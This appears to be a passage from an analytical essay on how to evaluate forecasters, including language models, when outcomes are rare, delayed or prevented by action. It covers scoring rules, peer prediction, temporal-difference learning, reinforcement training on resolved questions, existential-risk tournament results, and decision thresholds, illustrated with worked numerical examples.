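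When six models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. In forecasting, it averaged 0.037, so a starting belief 10 percentage points higher predicted an extra rise of about 0.4 points per reasoning step. More predictable changes in belief were associated with worse Brier scores on forecasting questions, but He and colleagues say they did not establish this link for predicting which papers a conference would accept. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, no slope was distinguishable from zero.

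Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, found instead that models changed their beliefs too much when they received new data. Five frontier models planned simulated experiments in fields such as protein engineering, saw the results and chose the next batch. The overreaction was greatest after the first results, and it occurred whether or not the prompt included chemical information that the models could have used to form an opinion beforehand.

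Akke and colleagues first had to correct for errors in measuring the models' beliefs, because such errors can make a model appear to overreact. Suppose a model's belief stays at 50%, but each measurement is randomly 10 points too high or too low. Two successive measurements then differ by 20 points half the time, which gives an average movement of 0.02 although the belief has not changed. The overreaction in the experiments remained after the correction. The same kind of error lowers the slope that He and colleagues measured, so it can't explain the positive slopes they found.

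The two results are compatible. A model may become more confident in its first opinion when it reasons without new evidence, yet abandon that opinion too quickly after a few noisy results. A developer therefore can't fix both faults by telling the model to always revise more or always revise less.

### Agreement as a substitute for the outcome

Without an outcome, an evaluator can also compare a forecaster with other forecasters. Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, asks forecasters to predict the typical answer of another skilled group. If forecasters expect that group to try hard and answer honestly, their own best estimate is usually also their best prediction of the group's answer. This makes the method attractive for questions whose answers can never be known, such as how many people would have died without a lockdown. But it gives forecasters a reason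 to hide unusual knowledge. If a forecaster believes the risk is 80% after seeing a confidential report, but expects the other group to say 40%, they get the best score by saying 40%.

The economists Nolan Miller and Richard Zeckhauser and the information scientist Paul Resnick introduced peer prediction in 2005. It rewards people according to how well their reports predict someone else's report. Suppose two inspectors examine a dam separately. If one sees a crack, the other has a 70% chance of seeing one too. If one sees no crack, the other has a 20% chance of seeing one. The organizer turns the first inspector's report into a 70% or 20% forecast that the second will report a crack, then gives the first a Brier penalty based on what the second reports. If the second inspector is honest, a first inspector who has seen a crack expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting it and 0.46 for denying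 it.

An inspector gets a lower average penalty by reporting honestly, as long as the other inspector is honest too. But if both always report "no crack" without looking, each gets a penalty of only 0.04, compared with an average of 0.18 if both are honest. Later versions of peer prediction try to reduce the advantage of agreeing without looking. None of them can identify an honest error that everyone shares, because no report contradicts it.

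This is a serious problem for language models, which learn from similar text and, as Spiro found, tend to make similar errors. If two models both give a 20% chance to events that happen 60% of the time, their disagreement is zero, but their expected Brier score is 0.40. A third model with the same error would make the evaluator more confident without revealing the error.

Market prices are a better standard when traders have money at stake and different sources of information, but they stop being an independent check once the forecaster can see them. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models given market data stayed close to the market's probabilities, though they were more cautious about outcomes that traders considered nearly certain. Prices also don't measure how likely an event would be if no one tried to prevent it. A bet on whether a town will flood pays based on what happens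 after the town closes its flood gates, so its price allows for the precautions traders expect.

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) applies the same idea to revisions. It treats the human crowd's forecast as a proxy for the ideal belief and compares the direction and size of a model's revisions with the crowd's. This can show, on the day important news appears, that a model has ignored it. But if the crowd overreacts, a model that copies the overreaction scores better than one that reacts correctly, because the correct revision looks too small.

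### Learning from the next forecast

A forecaster can also use its own later forecasts as a standard. The computer scientist Richard Sutton developed this idea in 1988 under the name temporal-difference learning. Suppose a system forecasts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. On Monday it says 50%, and on Tuesday, with newer information, it says 75%. Ordinary training would wait for Saturday and then move the forecast for days like Monday towards 100% or 0%. Temporal-difference learning moves it towards 75% on Tuesday:

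new forecast = old forecast + α × (next forecast − old forecast),

where α sets the size of the step. With α = 0.1, the forecast for days like Monday rises to 52.5%. On Saturday, the outcome takes the place of the next forecast.

The next forecast is a less noisy guide than the outcome to what the current forecast should be. Suppose it rains on 70% of Saturdays that follow Mondays like this one, and Tuesday's correct forecast for Saturday is 60% or 80%, equally often. The outcome has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while Tuesday's forecast has a variance of 0.01. The system would need 21 times as many weeks to estimate Monday's probability equally precisely from outcomes as from Tuesday's forecasts. This matters when each outcome takes years to arrive.

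The method depends on the later forecasts being right. If Tuesday's forecasts are all 20 points too low, Monday's will become too low as well. The actual weather corrects Friday's forecasts first, and these then correct the earlier days' forecasts in turn. Without any outcomes, the system can avoid predictable revisions by choosing almost any number and never changing it.

An intervention can also distort temporal-difference learning before the outcome is known. Suppose a hospital's model forecasts a 60% risk, staff treat the patient, and an hour later the model correctly lowers its forecast to 15%. Training that ignores the treatment will push the first forecast towards 15%, although the patient's untreated risk was 60%. The developer therefore has to record the treatment and either exclude such revisions from training or correct for them.

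### Training on resolved questions

Most recent work on language-model forecasters trains them on outcomes. In reinforcement learning, the model writes out its reasoning and a probability, receives a reward based on its score, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes the design that Turtel and colleagues used. The model being trained sees only information from before a certain date, and a separate, fixed model uses later information to determine the outcome.

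*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on resolved Polymarket questions. On 1,265 held-out questions, the best version trained on 10,000 questions had a Brier score of 0.199, down from 0.215 before training, and an average calibration error of 0.067, down from 0.089. The market's Brier score was 0.151, so training closed about a quarter of the gap between the model and the market. The scoring counted unreadable answers as forecasts of 50%, so some of the gain may have come from learning to answer in the right format.

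Later projects use larger models and more realistic tasks. According to *FutureWorld* (2026), Jeen and colleagues trained a model with 120 billion parameters on about 10,000 resolved questions and achieved "notable improvements" on a Metaculus benchmark, in work published by the company Thinking Machines Lab. *FutureWorld* proposes training on a continuing stream of open questions, with the model doing its own searches. Rewards arrive more slowly than with resolved questions, but the answers can't have been in the model's earlier training data.

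A single outcome is a noisy measure of a forecast's quality. If an event has a 70% chance, then three times in ten it won't happen, and a model that gave a lower probability will be rewarded for it. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, list this noise among the main difficulties and say that the scarcity of similar events makes it worse. They also warn that a model can earn rewards on such questions without learning to reason well. For example, a model that guesses "yes" for a bad reason still gets full credit when the event happens.

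A larger training set reduces the noise but not the effect of people's actions on the outcomes. Suppose that 100 banks get into trouble and 50 of them would fail without help. Governments rescue 40 of those 50, and the other 10 fail. A model trained on these outcomes to answer "Will this bank fail?" learns to predict 10%. That is the right answer for a depositor who expects governments to keep acting the same way. A finance minister who takes it as the risk of doing nothing would greatly underestimate that risk, which is 50%.

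Asking the model what will happen without a rescue doesn't necessarily help. Of the 60 banks that governments did not rescue, 10 failed, so a model trained on these cases learns to predict a 17% risk. The true risk without rescues is 50%, because governments chose to rescue the banks that needed it. The model's answers would still pass a consistency test, since a 40% chance of a rescue with no failures and a 60% chance of no rescue with a 17% failure rate give 10% overall. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists feedback between forecasts in use and the outcomes they predict as a problem for future research.

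### A wrong forecaster that passes

The bank model is at least right about what happens when governments behave as usual, but a forecaster can pass the same tests and be wrong even under ordinary conditions. Suppose a forecaster gives each of many new drugs a 50% chance of prolonging patients' lives. A year later, blood test results have improved for half of the drugs and worsened for the other half, as the forecaster expected. It raises its forecast to 80% for the first group and lowers it to 20% for the second. But the blood test results are unrelated to survival, and only 10% of the drugs in each group prolong lives.

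The forecaster's probabilities are consistent. Its probabilities for each event and its opposite add up to 100%. Its later forecasts of 80% and 20% average to the 50% with which it began, so temporal-difference learning has no error to correct in the initial forecast. Each revision has a movement of 0.3² = 0.09, which equals the fall in uncertainty from 0.25 to 0.16. Other forecasters and traders will also agree with it if they learned from the same textbooks.

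An evaluator could have caught a different mistake at this stage. If the blood test had improved for 80% of the drugs instead of half, most revisions would have been upward, and the average forecast would have risen from 50% to 68%. The movement test would still miss this mistake, because every forecast started at 50%, but checking whether the revisions average zero would catch it. Evidence that arrives before the outcome can show that a forecaster misjudged how likely that evidence was, but not that the forecaster misjudged how it relates to the outcome. Detecting that second error here requires waiting to see which patients live longer.

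When those results arrive, the forecaster's Brier score is 0.34, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. A careless rival might have given each drug a 12% chance of working and an 80% chance of not working. Because those figures add up to only 92%, the rival would have failed the consistency test on every drug, but its Brier score for whether the drugs work would have been 0.09.

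## How much should a track record count for a warning that will be acted on?

If people act on a warning, the outcome that would test it may never occur, and consistent probabilities can't replace that outcome. People then have to judge the warning by the forecaster's track record on other questions. Suppose a forecaster's 70% forecasts have come true 70% of the time. That record gives a town good reason to believe the same forecaster about a 70% risk of flooding only if the forecaster is as well calibrated on warnings people act on as on warnings they ignore.

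### The assumption behind the inference

Take all the cases to which a forecaster gave the same untreated risk p, and let A be 1 if people acted and 0 if they did not. The records show how often the event happened when A was 0. Applying that record to the other cases means assuming that

P(Y0 = 1 | p, A = 1) = P(Y0 = 1 | p, A = 0).

This is the exchangeability condition needed for weighting untreated patients, with the forecast in place of a patient's recorded history.

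Officials usually have reasons for ignoring a warning, so the warnings they ignore may not be representative of the ones they act on. If they ignore the weaker warnings, fewer of the ignored ones come true, and a good forecaster looks like an alarmist. A bad forecaster can also look accurate, which is harder to notice. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to each of 100 events, and officials act on the 60 that sound most dramatic. Without action, each of those 60 would have had only a 20% chance of happening. Of the 40 events that officials ignore, 24 happen, which matches the 60% forecast. The track record looks perfect, although the forecaster stated three times the true risk in every warning that officials acted on.

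The most useful cases are warnings that people failed to act on for reasons unrelated to the danger, such as a strike, a lost message or a lack of money, because these come close to a random sample of all the system's warnings. An evaluator can also check whether the warnings that weren't acted on resemble the others in subject and time horizon. A poor match is a good reason to doubt that the system's accuracy on them carries over to the others, though a close match doesn't prove that it does.

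### From elections to catastrophes

Disasters are rarer and more distant than the events in most track records. AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people on questions that resolve within months. But a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser, cited in *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, found no good data on whether short-range skill carries over to long-range forecasts.

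Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing AI development, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. They gave 1% and 2.2%. The blog's writer, whose movement is working for such a treaty, set the figures aside because the question was unlike those the systems had forecast well. He may well be right, but he admits that he rejected the forecasters the first time they seriously challenged his worldview. People can dismiss any unwelcome forecast this way unless they decide which questions a track record covers before they see the answers.

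Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that an excellent record on elections would give us no reason to believe a forecaster who announces that aliens will land within a year. They argue that human extinction caused by AI is similarly unlike anything forecasters have been tested on. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that records on nearer AI questions should still count. If the pace of AI progress keeps surprising someone, we have less reason to trust their claim that AI is all hype. Hickman worked for Metaculus, which collects such records.

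A track record counts for more when the new forecast relies on the same reasoning as the earlier ones. A forecast of extinction from AI combines judgements about when powerful AI will arrive, how dangerous it would be and how well people would respond. Forecasting AI benchmark results mainly tests the first of these judgements.

Hickman also points out that such forecasts include the chance that governments intervene. A published figure of 1% could therefore mean that the risk is 1% and nobody will reduce it, or that the risk would be 20% without intervention but governments have a 95% chance of preventing the event. Two forecasters who publish the same figure may disagree twentyfold about the risk without intervention.

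### What the existential-risk tournament found

The best direct evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The median AI expert put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

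By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the institute compared participants' accuracy on these short-run questions with their long-term risk estimates. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the more accurate participants were not clearly more or less worried than the rest, with correlations all close to zero and none statistically significant.

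In 2023, the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reported a different pattern. Participants who best predicted other participants' views tended to give lower estimates of risk. This apparent support for the lower estimates disappeared when participants were judged against actual events instead of other people's opinions.

A correlation near zero doesn't prove that accuracy and beliefs about risk are unrelated, because 38 questions measure individual skill poorly. With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.3 but only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected skill, the study would be expected to find a correlation of 0.15, and the result would not be significant about half the time.

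Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate overall, but superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the results that AI systems achieved on four tests, including gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while experts had given 24.6%. This is weak evidence that the experts are also more likely to be right about extinction, because all four results depended on how quickly AI was improving. If we count them as a single observation, they favour the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1, compared with about 65 to 1 if they were independent.

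Even a large ratio would support only part of the experts' case. Suppose a superforecaster's 0.38% comes from a 40% chance of powerful AI this century and a 0.95% chance that it would then cause extinction. If faster progress raises the first figure to 80%, the total rises to 0.76%, still about a quarter of the experts' median. Climate technology is another reason for caution, because experts again expected faster change than superforecasters did, but this time they were further from the truth. They forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. Superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

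Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. A forecaster who always expected things to continue as they are could therefore earn a good record on such questions but would miss every catastrophe.

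When the next group of questions resolves in 2030, we will learn whether accuracy over five to eight years is more informative about long-term estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, but it too says that extending this approach to long-range questions is an open problem.

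### How many quiet cases refute a rare danger?

A track record made up of rare dangers would be more relevant, but it would have to be very long. Suppose a forecaster claims a 5% risk in each of sixty comparable cases, nobody acts on the warnings, and the event never happens. If the claim were true and the cases independent, the probability of this would be

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046, or about 4.6%.

Sixty cases without an event are just enough to reject a claimed risk of 5% at the usual 5% significance level. They favour a forecaster who said 1% over one who said 5% by about 12 to 1, but they favour one who said 0.1% over one who said 1% by only 1.7 to 1. The number of cases required is roughly 3 divided by the claimed risk, and it grows tenfold if people act on every warning and prevent nine in ten events.

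| Claimed risk per case | Quiet cases needed if nobody acts | Quiet cases needed if action stops nine in ten events |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 600 |
| 1% | 300 | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 30,000 |

A hospital can collect 300 comparable cases, but the world does not have 300 comparable pandemics or wars between great powers.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ordinary scores can't detect a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. One always reports the true probability, while the other never goes below 1%. They calculate that the one who always reports the true probability would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score.

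These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, which adds a lot of noise. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under either score. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 would be enough. So we can detect whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks in fields with many such events, such as insurance or aviation. But again, good calibration in those fields may not transfer to AI catastrophes.

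Asking more questions would not help evaluate forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would be left to score a forecast that came true. Every score will come from a year in which humanity survived, so a forecast of 0% will always get a perfect score and beat an honest forecast of 5%, even if 5% is right. Proper scoring rules normally reward honest forecasts, but they can't here because extinction can never be recorded as an outcome.

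### When an error in the forecast changes the decision

A decision-maker often doesn't need to know the risk precisely. Let L be the loss if the disaster happens, C the cost of acting, and e the effectiveness of the action, meaning the share of the risk that it removes. Without action, the expected loss is pL. With action, it is C + (1 − e)pL. Acting is therefore better when

e × p × L > C.

Suppose a flood would cause $100 million of damage, and that closing the gates and evacuating would cost $9 million and stop nine in ten floods. The town should act if the chance of a flood without these measures is above 9/(0.9 × 100), or 10%.

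| True untreated risk | Expected loss prevented | Net gain from acting |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $72 million | $63 million |
| 40% | $36 million | $27 million |
| 12% | $10.8 million | $1.8 million |
| 8% | $7.2 million | −$1.8 million |
| 1% | $0.9 million | −$8.1 million |

If the forecast is 80% and the truth is 40%, the error is serious, but the town should still act. The forecast would have to be eight times too high to change the decision, so even a mediocre track record may justify acting on it. A forecast of 12% when the truth is 8% is a much smaller error, yet it leads to the wrong choice because it crosses the 10% threshold for acting. Few track records could rule out an error that small, but it costs the town only $1.8 million on average. The expensive mistakes come from large errors that cross the threshold, such as a forecast of 12% when the truth is 1%.

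The same reasoning shows when the tournament's disagreement about AI matters. Suppose a government values avoiding an AI catastrophe at $10 trillion, and a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk. If the measure costs $1 billion, it is worthwhile when the risk is above 0.1%. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the experts' 3% both exceed that threshold, so the government needn't decide which group to believe. If the measure costs $10 billion, the threshold rises to 1%, and the choice depends on which group is right, which no track record has settled. This example treats both medians as the risk without prevention, although they probably allow for some.

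A decision-maker who can't choose between two forecasters should average their forecasts, weighting each by its credibility. If forecasts of 1% and one in a million seem equally credible, the average is about 0.5%. The higher forecast largely determines the average, so a single alarmist can have great influence. A forecast of 50% adds five percentage points even if the decision-maker gives it only a one-in-ten chance of being right. If the possible loss is large enough, the rule will recommend acting on a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing public policy on such figures, because governments owe people a justification for burdensome restrictions, which may affect some people much more than others. The rule doesn't answer this objection, because it counts only the total burden.

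It also requires an estimate of e, which may be no better supported than p. Overestimating effectiveness tenfold distorts the decision as much as overestimating the risk tenfold. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose asking forecasters to estimate the risk with and without a policy, then comparing the reduction, which is e × p, with the policy's cost. They acknowledge that nobody can ever objectively resolve such claims, and suggest reciprocal scoring instead.

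Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock would keep any extra penalty for underestimating a catastrophe out of the forecast and let policy-makers apply it when they decide. Some people would prefer to build that penalty into the scoring rule, but the stakes may then count twice. If a forecaster raises a 4% flood risk to 12% because floods are terrible, the town will multiply the inflated risk by the full $100 million and act. Acting costs $9 million, but at a 4% risk it prevents an expected loss of only $3.6 million.

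Acting on a forecast can be the right decision without showing that the forecast was accurate. A town that rightly acts on a 12% flood risk would have stayed dry 88% of the time anyway. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, told a Harvard Kennedy School conference session in June 2026 that disaster managers should judge success by the harm avoided, such as when 4,000 people die instead of 100,000. This measure gives credit for partial protection, but the 100,000 is an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. An agency that makes the estimate after the event can make its results look better by raising it.

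### Keeping a usable record

Forecasters can prevent this by writing down the risk without action and the expected effect of the action before the outcome is known. The entries must be numbers. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting tournaments, told the same session that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%. A record for the town's flood might contain four entries.

| Entry | Example | How an evaluator can use it |
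|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 80% chance that the river rises above 6 metres by Friday | Score it against the river gauge |
| Untreated risk | 76% chance that the town floods if the gates stay open | Score it if the gates stay open |
| Expected effect | Closing the gates cuts the risk to about 8% | Compare it with how often towns flood after closing their gates |
| Action taken | Gates closed on Thursday evening | Use it to separate treated and untreated cases |

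The forecast of the hazard itself is the most valuable part of the record because evaluators can score it however people respond. A storm's path and wind speed do not depend on whether people evacuate, but the number of casualties does. Forecasters should therefore give a separate probability for the hazard whenever the response can't alter it. A good record on river levels doesn't show how often high water would flood a town if nobody acted. Estimating that requires engineering evidence or cases where nobody acted on the warning.

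Evaluators should separate cases in which people may have prevented the event from the rest. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 70% chance of happening if nobody acts. People ignore 40 of the warnings, and 28 of those events happen. People act on the other 60, and none of those events happen. The Brier score for the ignored warnings is 0.21. If an evaluator counts the other 60 as false alarms, the score for all 100 worsens to 0.378. If the evaluator counts them as successes, it improves to 0.138. The forecaster could then improve it further by claiming near-certainty about any event that people were sure to prevent.

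The true score against untreated outcomes must lie between 0.138 and 0.378. An evaluator can publish this range with the score of 0.21 and the number of cases it is based on, so that readers can see that more than half of the record is missing.

Forecasting platforms usually don't separate cases in this way. On an ordinary yes-or-no question about a disaster, a prevented disaster resolves as "no", so the score combines the forecaster's judgement of the danger with their judgement of the response. Metaculus' competition rules allow for annulled and ambiguous questions, but a prevented disaster is neither, since the answer is clear. The platform's conditional pairs are better suited to warnings. In each pair, forecasters estimate the probability of an event if another event happens and if it doesn't, so they could record the risk with and without a precaution, subject to the usual limits of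 conditional forecasts.

Weather services can check many warnings, such as those for tornadoes, against the hazard itself. But in its 2015 guidelines, the World Meteorological Organization encouraged services to also warn people about the weather's likely impact, which makes a warning more relevant to those who have to act. It also recommended tools and networks for verifying these forecasts. Reports of damage and injuries describe what happened after people responded, so a service that collects them also needs to record who evacuated, which roads were closed and when. It can still score its wind and rain forecasts separately.
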